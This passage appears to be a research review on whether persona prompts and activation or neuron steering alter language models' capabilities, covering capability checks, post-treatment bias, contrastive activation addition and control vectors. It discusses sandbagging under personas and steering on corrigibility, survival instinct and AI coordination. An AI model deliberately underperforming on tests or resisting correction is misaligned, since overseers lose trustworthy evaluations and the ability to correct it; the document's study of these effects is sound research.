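Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, found that steering a model's personality can have a large effect on its capabilities. They steered four models by changing the activity of neurons associated with five personality traits, raising or lowering one trait at a time. All ten settings improved average accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten also lowered accuracy on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, with the largest drop,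 39.5 points, for low extraversion. Since raising and lowering a trait both hurt reasoning, at least part of the loss is probably general damage rather than an effect of personality. The gain on IFEval is also a problem because a variant that follows instructions better might complete more requests without being more cooperative.

Multiple-choice knowledge tests are popular capability checks because they are large and cheap to run, but an agent also has to plan, use tools, keep track of long documents and anticipate what others will do. Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, told models that they had a certain gender, origin, religion or profession and gave them agent tasks. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's scores with no persona and with one describing it as "from Africa".

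| Task | No persona | "From Africa" |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive card game | 71.2 | 45.0 |
| Household tasks in a simulation | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Operating-system commands | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| Database queries | 33.7 | 32.7 |
| Online shopping | 57.0 | 57.7 |

The smaller differences could be due to chance. But someone who had checked only database queries would have missed a 26-point drop in the card game, the task most like the games researchers use to study cooperation. Model compression can have similarly uneven effects. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that storing weights in 4 bits lowered performance by 1% to 3% in tool use and multi-step planning, but by 10% to 15% in more realistic agent tasks.

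The best capability check is therefore a version of the downstream task in which the disposition has little effect on performance. If the behavior of interest is helping colleagues on a software team, researchers could assign each variant similar programming jobs of its own, with the same tools and equally long documents. For a prisoner's dilemma, they could ask what each player earns from a given pair of moves, or which move earns the most against an opponent who copies the previous move. These questions have right answers that cooperative and selfish players should agree on.

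Disposition affects scores on some tests that appear to measure only capability. On a test with no penalty for wrong answers, a cautious variant that leaves questions blank will score lower than one that guesses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model success as most likely when a disposition falls within an "ideal band" for the task. A good capability check has a wide band, so variants with very different dispositions can do equally well.

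The capability check must also apply the manipulation in the same way as the downstream task. Bhandari and Wade first used MMLU and added their steering vector only at the latest token. Accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength because the model answers a multiple-choice question in one step, so it received the vector only once. When they added the vector at all tokens, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to math problems that the model solves in writing, where the vector acts again at each new token.

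The most relevant tests are often the smallest. The realistic tasks that Dong and colleagues used come in sets of 20 to 90. With 90 tasks, if 10% change between success and failure, the lower bound would be about 6.5 points below zero. Requiring several capabilities to pass makes it even harder to show that capability stayed the same. If each of five independent tests has an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, all five will pass only about a third of the time. Pooling the items into one test is more precise, but it could hide a serious loss in one skill.

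### When capability does change

One remedy is to discard any variant that fails the check, preferably before measuring its downstream behavior. This keeps the comparison simple, but the strongest manipulations are the most likely to fail, so the results may cover only mild changes in disposition. (Researchers who use steering can limit this problem by setting a capability budget when they choose the strength.)

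Discarding variants is also only as reliable as the check, since a damaged variant can pass by luck. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) simulated a similar problem in surveys. Analyzing only the respondents who passed three attention checks gave substantially biased estimates when the checks were imperfect, but the bias shrank as the checks became more accurate. Retesting the surviving variants on new items would catch some of the damaged ones that passed by luck.

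Discarding individual failed runs is riskier than discarding a whole variant. When Bhandari and Wade steered models toward longer reasoning, some runs hit the length limit or fell into repetition. They excluded these runs when measuring length but also reported the failure rate, because the failures were not random and could include the longest runs. If researchers drop only the runs in which an agent breaks down, they compare the manipulated agent's better runs with the unmodified agent's typical runs.

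The other remedy is to keep every variant and adjust statistically for accuracy. This resembles the earlier use of a capability score to compare different models, except that here the manipulation has changed the score. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023) explain in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that controlling for something the treatment affected can bias the estimated effect, a problem they call post-treatment bias.

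It can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose, for example, that a persona lowers accuracy by 2 points only because it disrupts the answer format, and doesn't change how many requests an agent completes. The researchers write many paraphrases of the persona and of a neutral prompt. Some paraphrases happen to make the model more careful, and each point of accuracy gained through care comes with a 1.5-point rise in the request completion rate.

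If the researchers adjust for accuracy, they in effect compare persona prompts with neutral prompts that have equal accuracy. But a persona prompt can match a neutral one only if its wording makes the model careful enough to make up for the 2 points lost to formatting. That extra care also raises completed requests by 3 points, so the regression shows a 3-point persona effect when the true effect is zero. The unadjusted comparison would have correctly shown no effect.

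Controlling for accuracy can also remove a real effect. If a variant puts less effort into everything because it is uncooperative, the adjustment removes the part of the effect that comes from low effort. But if the manipulation has damaged a skill that the downstream task needs, an estimate that doesn't control for accuracy includes the effect of that damage.

In ordinary experiments, researchers can often avoid post-treatment bias by measuring the control variable before the treatment. That doesn't help here, because all variants start as the same model, with the same capability. Blackwell and colleagues also calculate the range of effects consistent with the data under different assumptions, and a study of variants could report its result with and without adjusting for capability.

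A better comparison, when possible, is with a control manipulation that causes the same capability loss without changing the disposition, as the random vector did in the invented steering example. Researchers can set the control's strength using only the capability check. The two manipulations should damage the same skills, though, because a vector that damages planning is a poor control for one that damages arithmetic, even if both lower average accuracy by 2 points.

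## Do persona prompts leave capability unchanged?

Whether a persona prompt changes capability depends on the persona and the model. A prompt that made GPT-4.1 describe itself as extremely disagreeable lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than a point, while one that made it describe itself as extremely careless and lazy lowered its accuracy by 17 points.

### Building and checking a trait prompt

Both prompts follow a method from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in a peer-reviewed version as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The method uses the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure in people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Serapio-García and colleagues took 70 pairs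 of opposite adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to these traits and expanded the list to 104. Cooperation belongs to agreeableness, which includes the pair "uncooperative" and "cooperative". Words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" set the intensity, which gives nine levels for each trait.

A shortened prompt for high agreeableness would ask the model to match the description "I'm extremely trustful, extremely honest and extremely cooperative." To check that the prompt worked, researchers keep the description in place and add a statement from a personality questionnaire, such as "I value cooperation over competition". The model rates from 1 to 5 how accurately the statement describes it. The main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, and the model rates each one separately so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. In 11 of 12 models, the rank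 correlation between the prompted level and the resulting score averaged at least .80.

This mostly shows that the model understood the description, because the adjectives and the statements describe the same traits in similar words.

Prompts also tend to shift a trait further in one direction than in the other. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put lists of principles into models' prompts, then asked whether the models would make certain statements. Many models started near one end of a trait, and many also responded more to prompts in one direction. GPT-4.1's agreeableness score starts at 4.13. The "extremely" agreeable prompt raises it by 0.79 and the opposite prompt lowers it by 3.13, so a study of cooperation that uses such prompts will get most of its range from uncooperative variants.

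### What happened to GPT-4.1

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested how trait prompts affect capability and safety scores. They used the 104 adjective pairs on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models. Each trait had a high, a medium and a low prompt, and the high and low prompts included the word "extremely". The models answered the IPIP-NEO and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others).

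MMLU tested capability. The safety tests were TruthfulQA, WMDP, the five parts of ETHICS and a sycophancy test. In the sycophancy test, the model answers a knowledge question and the researchers then dispute its answer. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's results. Questionnaire scores range from 1 to 5, and the other scores are percent correct. "First answers" are the model's answers in the sycophancy test before the researchers dispute them.

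| Persona | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | MMLU | First answers | TruthfulQA | ETHICS (commonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.13 | 4.05 | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 71.4 |
| All traits medium | 3.07 | 3.00 | 84.5 | 81.2 | 87.1 | 70.5 |
| Low conscientiousness | 2.85 | 1.10 | 67.8 | 64.0 | 44.4 | 38.7 |
| Low agreeableness | 1.00 | 2.68 | 83.8 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 41.3 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | 1.13 | 2.07 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 45.0 |
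| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high extraversion | 1.08 | 1.17 | 83.7 | 66.2 | 74.2 | 40.6 |

Low conscientiousness worsened results on every test. TruthfulQA scores fell by 39 points and scores on the five parts of ETHICS fell by 26 to 34, while the model changed 98.8% of disputed answers, up from 9.5%. MMLU scores also fell, by 17 points, so it's hard to tell how much of the other changes came from disposition rather than reduced capability.

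The combination with high neuroticism lowered capability substantially by one measure but barely by another. It lowered the commonsense ethics score by 26.4 points and MMLU by only 0.5, and Fitz and colleagues present it as evidence that a persona can damage safety while leaving capability almost unchanged. But the first answers in the sycophancy test are also answers to knowledge questions, and their accuracy fell by 16.7 points.

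Low agreeableness alone does better on both checks, losing 0.8 points on MMLU and 0.5 on first answers, and it lowered the commonsense ethics score even further, by 30.1 points. If Fitz and colleagues used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions and 10% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% interval for the MMLU loss would run from 0.3 to 1.3 points, which is within a tolerance of 2 points but not 1.

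The last row is harder to explain. Its prompt combines low conscientiousness with two other traits, and the conscientiousness score is almost the same as with the low-conscientiousness prompt alone (1.17 against 1.10). Yet MMLU is 16 points higher and TruthfulQA 30 points higher, a difference that the conscientiousness scores alone give no reason to expect. Perhaps "lazy" and "careless" have less influence in a longer list of adjectives.

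### The other models

The table below gives the change in percentage points for each model.

| Model | MMLU, low conscientiousness | ETHICS (commonsense), low conscientiousness | MMLU, low agreeableness | ETHICS (commonsense), low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −16.8 | −32.7 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.1 | −4.5 | −1.8 | −32.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −2.7 | −4.8 | −1.4 | −20.2 |
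| Llama-3-70B | −8.0 | −21.8 | −4.4 | −28.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.6 | −11.7 | −10.9 | −20.0 |

Fitz and colleagues write that low conscientiousness reduced the scores of GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B and Llama-4-Maverick on safety tasks by 20 to 40 points. Their tables don't support this for Maverick, whose largest drop on TruthfulQA or any part of ETHICS was 12 points. The low-conscientiousness prompt brought all five models to a conscientiousness score between 1.0 and 1.3, but the size of the effect varies too much between models to predict it for a new one.

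Prompting for low agreeableness, the trait closest to uncooperativeness, had a more consistent effect. It lowered the commonsense ethics score by at least 20 points in every model, and it lowered MMLU by less than 2 points in the three models with the highest MMLU scores. The smallest model lost 11 points on MMLU, so the same prompt can change disposition while leaving capability mostly intact in one model but not in another.

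Fitz and colleagues also varied the tone of the conscientiousness prompts (poetic, academic, childlike), the order of the adjectives and the random sampling of answers. Averaged over these variations, MMLU was 86.2% with high conscientiousness and 82.2% with low, and the commonsense ethics score was 69.2% and 54.9%. The difference is therefore not due to one lucky wording. (The appendix also gives an MMLU gap of 14.6 points, which doesn't match its table.)

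Persona prompts can change capability partly because some of their adjectives describe ability as much as disposition. The low-conscientiousness list includes "unsure" and "careless", and the low-openness list includes "unintelligent" and "unanalytical". The low-openness prompt lowered Llama-3-70B's MMLU score by 5.4 points, though it lowered GPT-4.1's by only 0.4. Researchers who want to change only a disposition could leave such words out and see whether the questionnaire score still changes.

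### Answers in character

Nearly all the outcomes in this study are answers to multiple-choice questions, and none is an action by an agent working on a task. The low-agreeableness prompt contains the words "immoral" and "dishonest", so it's not surprising that the model gives bad answers about morality. The commonsense part of ETHICS asks whether an action is clearly wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 41.3%. Unless the scoring program failed to read many of the answers, the model could probably still recognize the right ones and was answering as its character would.

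The sycophancy test comes closest to measuring behavior, because the model has to respond to someone who disagrees with it. Low agreeableness made GPT-4.1 less sycophantic, and the share of answers it changed fell from 9.5% to 1.6%. So a persona that makes a model worse on one safety test can make it better on another. It would take a separate test to find out whether a persona that gives immoral answers also acts immorally when it has tools and a goal.

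### The dispute over safetywashing

Fitz and colleagues dispute the warning in *Safetywashing* that progress on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and ETHICS may only reflect more capable models. Their reply has two parts:

- A persona can change these scores in a model whose MMLU score hardly moves, so the benchmarks must measure something besides capability.
- Models may also differ in personality, which could explain some of the progress that people attribute to scale. Safety researchers therefore shouldn't neglect a benchmark just because it correlates with capability.

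The evidence for the first part is good. High extraversion, for example, lowered GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA score by 4.6 points and its MMLU score by 0.1. But Ren and colleagues' correlations describe differences between models, and those differences can remain when every model's score changes. If a teacher tells a class to answer a math test carelessly, all the scores will fall, but the better students will probably still score higher than the others.

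Across the five models in the paper's tables, TruthfulQA scores correlated .93 with MMLU scores when no persona was used. Prompting for high extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 9 points in every model, but the correlation barely changed, at .94.

The same tables allow a rough test of the second part. If differences in personality caused the correlation between TruthfulQA and MMLU, it should weaken when all the models have the same personality. The prompt that sets every trait to medium makes them nearly the same on the questionnaire, where all five models score between 3.0 and 3.2 on every trait. The correlation under that prompt was .87, so most of it seems to remain. But with only five models, the 95% interval runs from about −.05 to .99, and three of the five are Llama models, so personality could still explain a fair part of the correlation.

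Fitz and colleagues concede that they did not "fully cross personality interventions with fixed-capability controls". To do so, researchers could give every persona to each of several versions of a model that differ in capability, then compare personas only where accuracy had stayed the same on more than one capability test. This would show whether a persona's effect depends on capability. Testing Ren and colleagues' claim about differences between models would still require measuring personality in a larger set of models.

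So the within-model result and the between-model correlation are compatible. A persona can change a model's TruthfulQA score even if the benchmark is a poor way to tell whether a new model is more honest or just more capable.

### Personas that make a model underperform

Fitz and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's lower scores under a low-conscientiousness persona may be a form of "sandbagging", or performing below one's ability on a test. On this view, the model can still answer correctly, but the persona makes it answer less carefully.

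GPT-4.1 still got about 84% on MMLU with combined personas that included low conscientiousness, which supports the idea that the knowledge is intact. It's less clear how the losses come about. MMLU questions have four options, so a fall from 84.6% to 67.8% could mean that the model guessed on about 28% of the questions or that it deliberately answered about 20% wrongly, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

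The prompt describes someone lazy and careless, and a model that follows it will do careless work. These results don't show that the model is hiding its ability for reasons of its own, which the word "sandbagging" often suggests.

Prompting GPT-4.1 to be low in conscientiousness lowered its accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, by 14 to 19 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fitz and colleagues count this drop as a loss of safety, while Ren and colleagues treat a lower WMDP score as safer. Neither description fits well, because the knowledge is still in the model and another prompt can bring it out. A developer who tested the model only with the low-conscientiousness prompt would underestimate what it could help someone do.

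In a within-model study of cooperation, careless work can look like a lack of cooperation, so researchers would need to score the quality of an agent's work separately from whether it tried to help.

### Stronger reasoning models

*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether personas affect performance. Newer results still vary by model and task, so even stronger models may not keep their accuracy in every persona.

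*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) gave models 21 demographic personas and had them label hateful posts. Qwen3-32B did significantly worse with 16 of the personas, while Mistral-Medium did significantly better with 11. On commonsense questions and movie-review sentiment, most differences were not significant. Whether a post is hateful is partly a matter of judgment, so some of the changes in accuracy may reflect a difference in opinion rather than skill.

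*PTCBENCH* (2026) used situations such as divorce and unemployment instead of adjectives, and tested the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120b on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. Situations that raised the model's openness score by around 20% improved its accuracy by up to 20%, while other situations lowered its accuracy. In the Qwen2.5 family, Chen and colleagues found that changing a model's personality through its neurons affected reasoning most at 7 billion parameters and much less at 14 billion. Larger models may be less affected, but GPT-OSS-120b is far larger than either and its accuracy still changed a lot.

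The type of training may matter more. Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model gets a reward only if its final answer is correct. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *PerMix-RLVR* that this makes accuracy less dependent on the persona. In their simplified theory, a model that answers correctly with probability μ under some persona before training will, after ideal training with that persona, do so with probability

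$$\frac{k\mu}{k\mu + 1 - \mu}$$

Here k is how strongly training favors correct answers over incorrect ones. Suppose k is 10 and accuracy before training is 60% with one persona and 30% with another. Training raises these to 94% and 81%, so the weaker persona's accuracy goes from half of the stronger persona's to 86% of it.

Oh and colleagues tested this by training copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school math and giving each copy 16 personas not seen in training. They measured accuracy on harder math problems and used a separate test to score how well each copy stayed in character.

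| Training | Accuracy with worst persona | Accuracy with best persona | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Reinforcement learning without personas | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with varied personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between personas only slightly, from 17.4 to 15.6 points, and made the model slightly worse at staying in character. Adding personas to the training more than halved the original gap and improved role-play. The benefit only partly carried over to programming. On easy coding problems, the worst persona's accuracy was 74% of the best persona's before training, 72% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 77% after training with personas.

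A persona that leaves accuracy unchanged is useful in a within-model study only if it still changes the disposition. When Oh and colleagues asked two models to solve math problems as a kindergartener, an AI judge found the older Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of comparisons and less childlike in 33.0%. Qwen3-32B, the model trained with reinforcement learning, might pass a capability check partly because it ignores more of the persona. To compare the models fairly, researchers would have to measure how much accuracy each loses for the same change in disposition, and measure that change by something other than the model's self-description.

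## How far can activation steering go before capability falls?

Researchers adjust the strength of a persona prompt with words such as "very" and "extremely", but in activation steering they set a number, which they can raise in small steps until the model's capability suffers. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched for the strongest steering that could be applied to four models without too much loss of capability. When Raj limited the loss on each of three capability tests to 3 percentage points, 40 of the 55 settings chosen still changed behavior and stayed within the limit on new questions. But the settings chosen under this limit also lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on school math problems, which the limit did not cover.

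### How contrastive activation addition works

Raj used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model passes each token through a series of layers (28 or 32 in the models Raj tested). Between layers, a list of about 4,000 numbers represents the token, and each layer adds its output to that list. CAA changes the list at one chosen layer.

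To make a steering vector for cooperativeness, researchers would write questions that each have a cooperative and an uncooperative answer. They would run the model on every question twice, once with each answer attached, and record the activations at the answer, h⁺ and h⁻. With N questions, the vector for layer ℓ is the average difference:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell} - h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

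To see why this works, suppose each activation is the sum of a part that depends on the question, a part that is +d for the cooperative answer and −d for the uncooperative one, and noise. Subtracting the uncooperative activation from the cooperative one cancels the question part and leaves 2d plus noise. Averaging over many pairs then shrinks the noise. However, anything else that consistently separates the two answers becomes part of d. If the cooperative answers are also friendlier, the vector will steer toward friendliness too.

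While the model writes its answer, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activation x at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha v_\ell$$

A positive α steers toward the disposition, and a negative α of the same size steers equally far in the opposite direction. The best layer to steer differs between models. Raj found it 35% to 52% of the way through Mistral and two Llama models, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

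An α that barely changes the activations at one layer can overwhelm them at another, because their length varies with the layer and the model, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) explains. A more comparable measure of strength divides the length of the added vector by r, the average length of the activations at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}{r_\ell}$$

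If the activations have a length of 100 and the steering vector a length of 10, an α of 2 gives an η of 20%. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) aimed for an η of about 15%, which required an α of about 20 in a model with 8 billion parameters and about 26 in one with 3 billion.

Steering at the same relative strength can still disturb a model more at one layer than at another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scales its steering by the length of the activations, which in one small model was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same settings therefore produced steering about 2.5 times as strong in absolute terms at layer 24, and the model's text became incoherent.

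### Why the cost rises faster than the effect

A model represents many features as directions in the same space, and these directions overlap. Steering along one of them also moves the activation along others, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, call collateral damage. If f is the direction of some other feature, adding αv moves the activation along f by α times the overlap between f and v. Nguyen and colleagues square these unwanted shifts and average them, which for simple addition gives

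$$\text{collateral damage} = \alpha^2\, v^{\top}\Sigma\, v$$

The matrix Σ, estimated from the model's activations on ordinary text, describes how much disturbing each direction matters. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as the disturbance measured using Σ rose, with correlations stronger than −.9.

Because the formula squares α, doubling the strength quadruples the damage. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is how much steering changes the model's probabilities for the next token on unrelated prompts. It shows that for weak steering, this divergence also grows with the square of the strength, while the change in a behavior score grows only in proportion to the strength. Halving the strength therefore halves the effect but removes about three quarters of the disturbance. This approximation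 fails for strong steering, so researchers still have to measure the loss of capability at each strength.

### Capability budgets in practice

Raj tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards) and AI coordination. AI coordination is the closest of these to cooperation. A model scores high on it by favoring cooperation with other AI systems over acting independently. Its questions come from a collection about risks from advanced AI, so a high score isn't necessarily desirable. The final test has only 82 AI coordination questions, compared with 300 for sycophancy.

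Each question has two answers, and the behavior score is the probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behavior. For each model and behavior, Raj chose the layer where steering had the largest combined effect in the two directions, without looking at capability. Raj then tried steering strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer, in steps of 0.5.

The capability check used about 1,500 questions each from MMLU, the science test ARC-Challenge and the commonsense test HellaSwag. With a budget of 1 point of lost accuracy, for example, a steering strength was acceptable only if the lower 95% confidence bound for the change in accuracy was at least −1 point on all three tests. This is a one-sided version of the equivalence test described earlier. Raj then picked the acceptable strength with the largest effect on behavior, or zero if no acceptable strength was useful.

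After freezing these choices, Raj tested them on new questions. A setting passed if it still had a detectable effect on behavior and stayed within the budget on all three capability tests.

| Capability budget | Settings that used any steering (of 56) | Passed both tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The 56 settings are every combination of four models, seven behaviors and two directions. The shares exclude settings with a strength of zero. The 1-point budget produced a usable setting in only 16% of all 56 cases.

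The effects on behavior were nearly the same on new questions. Across the 109 distinct settings chosen under the three budgets, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used to choose the strength and 12.4 points on new ones. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behavior, so almost all the failures were on the capability check.

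Some of those settings might have passed a larger test, so their failure doesn't show that most of them did real damage. If steering had no true effect on accuracy, we would expect the lower bound from 1,500 questions to stay above −1 point only if fewer than 4% of the answers switched between right and wrong. With a 3-point budget, up to 35% could switch. Raj likewise notes that failures at 1 point may partly reflect wide confidence intervals.

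How the models compared also depended on the budget. With a 1-point budget, four of Mistral's five settings passed and none of Llama 2's three did. With a 3-point budget, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, 12 of 14.

### What control vectors can rule out

To test whether disturbance alone could explain the changes in behavior, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vector, 20 of each kind.

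| Control vector | What it has in common with the CAA vector | Settings in which CAA had a clearly larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Length | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Random, matched on KL divergence | Disturbance of the model's output on unrelated prompts | 92 of 109 (84%) |
| Shuffled | Questions and method, but with the two answers swapped in a random half or so of the pairs | 79 of 109 (72%) |

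"Clearly larger" means above the 97.5th percentile of the 20 controls. On average, each kind of control moved behavior in the intended direction by less than half a percentage point, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the 12.4-point effect of CAA.

The shuffled vectors were the hardest to beat, probably because some of them were close to the real one. Luo and colleagues studied this problem with a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and found that a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above .5 with the real vector. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If most pairs differ in roughly the same direction, reversing half of them cancels most of the average difference, but the small remainder still tends to lie along that direction, forward or backward. Scaling the remainder up to full length then restores much of the original vector.

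Only four of 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had cosines above .8 with it. So a shuffled vector that works as well as the real one is weak evidence that the real one is nonspecific. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines next to the results.

Ordinary random vectors avoid this overlap, but they can still affect behavior. In the same experiment, random vectors matched on KL divergence produced an average of 26.5% of the real vector's effect. Without a control, researchers would have attributed that share of the effect to the intended disposition.

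Answer labels can also mislead researchers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares CAA with random vectors of the same length. CAA had an average standardized advantage of 4.94 with the original answer labels and none with reversed labels. A vector can therefore steer a model partly toward a label rather than the answer it stands for. To control for this in a prisoner's dilemma, researchers should make option A mean "cooperate" in half the games and "defect" in the other half.

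Raj measured how the controls affected behavior but not capability, so we don't know how much a random vector of the same strength would have lowered accuracy. This matters for a within-model design because, as in the invented steering example, researchers need both measurements to separate the effect of cooperativeness from the effect of damage to the model.

### Losses outside the budget

Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each setting was tested on only 64 problems, so one problem was worth 1.6 points, and the loss was statistically detectable in only 14 of 56 settings. The average is better evidence of a general loss than any single result, although all the settings were tested on the same problems.

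As in Bhandari and Wade's study, multiple-choice tests may have missed a loss that appears when the model writes out its solution. Steering also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 6.6%. Perplexity rose more with stronger steering (rank correlation .82).

Some effects on behavior also disappeared when the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing between two. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the responses from 0 to 4.

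| Behavior | Steered away | No steering | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering the model toward hallucination made it hallucinate more, but so did steering it away, which suggests that the steering disturbed the model instead of controlling the behavior. Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to finish its answer within 4,096 tokens. Raj removed those prompts from the comparison, so the table leaves out some of the worst breakdowns.

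Raj did not test AI coordination in open-ended responses, and a steering vector that raises cooperation on two-choice questions may have little effect, or a different effect, on an agent that negotiates in its own words.

### Steering individual neurons

Researchers can also change a model's neurons, which are units inside each layer that produce a single number each. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this for the Big Five personality traits in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*. They had a model answer questions as, for example, an agreeable person and a disagreeable one. They counted a neuron as one for high agreeableness if the share of tokens it was active on was at least 10 percentage points higher in the agreeable answers. In Llama-3-8B, the method selected around 20,000 neurons.

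To make the model more agreeable, they switch off the neurons for low agreeableness and raise the activity n of those for high agreeableness:

$$n' = n + \gamma\, a_{95}\, f(\delta), \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(|\delta| - 0.15)}}$$

Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual activity, δ is the difference in how often it was active, and γ sets the overall strength. With their γ of 1.4, a neuron that was active 15 points more often gets a boost of 70% of a₉₅, and a larger difference gives a larger boost.

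Deng and colleagues chose the γ that gave the highest personality scores while keeping the text about as fluent as with persona prompts. A model can write fluently while reasoning badly, so fluency alone doesn't show that capability is intact. They report slight declines on most general benchmarks. The losses were clearest for high neuroticism, while scores rose on every task for high conscientiousness.

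Chen and colleagues found much larger losses with the same method. All ten of their personas raised scores on the instruction-following test IFEval and lowered them on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Low extraversion lowered the BBH score by 39.5 points, from an average of about 62% without steering to about 22%. The other benchmarks were GSM8K, MuSR for multi-step reasoning, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA for expert knowledge.

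### Is the trait responsible, or the disturbance?

Since the effect of a trait should reverse with the steering while general damage often doesn't, we can split the changes in accuracy, H for the high end of the trait and L for the low end, into a part that they share and a part that reverses:

$$\text{shared} = \frac{H + L}{2}, \qquad \text{reversing} = \frac{H - L}{2}$$

On IFEval, every H and L is a gain of between 10.9 and 15.1 points. The shared part is therefore at least 10.9 points for every trait and the reversing part is at most 2.1, so little of the gain depends on which end of a trait the researchers chose.

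Steering toward low extraversion lowered the BBH score by 39.5 points, and steering toward high extraversion also lowered it. The part of the loss shared by both directions must therefore be more than 19.7 points, at least half of the drop from low extraversion.

Chen and colleagues compare the personas only with the unsteered model. They report no control that changes randomly chosen neurons by similar amounts, which could show whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect. General damage could plausibly explain the shared loss in reasoning, but it doesn't easily explain why instruction following improved. Perhaps all the steered runs differed from the unsteered ones in some other way, such as the format of the answers.

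Comparing the high and low versions of a trait removes any change in capability that they share. Chen and colleagues report that, averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with high openness than with low openness. The gap was 10.4 points for extraversion, 6.5 for agreeableness, 5.8 for conscientiousness and −1.9 for neuroticism. Cooperation is part of agreeableness, so a study comparing the high and low versions of agreeableness would need to account for their difference in capability.

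The traits may not cause these gaps, because steering toward the high and low ends may disturb the model by different amounts. CAA adds a vector for one end and subtracts it for the other, so the two changes at least have equal length. The neuron method boosts a different set of neurons for each end, and the sets can differ in size and in how much they matter for reasoning.

Steering with a trait vector or its exact reverse can lower the quality of a model's answers. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) used mean-difference vectors for seven traits to steer models as they wrote short answers to school exam questions. Steering Qwen3-4B toward the opposite of a trait lowered answer quality for all seven traits. Two of the most harmful directions were "serious" and "factual", which should have suited an exam. For many traits, steering toward the trait also lowered quality.

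### Steering compared with prompting

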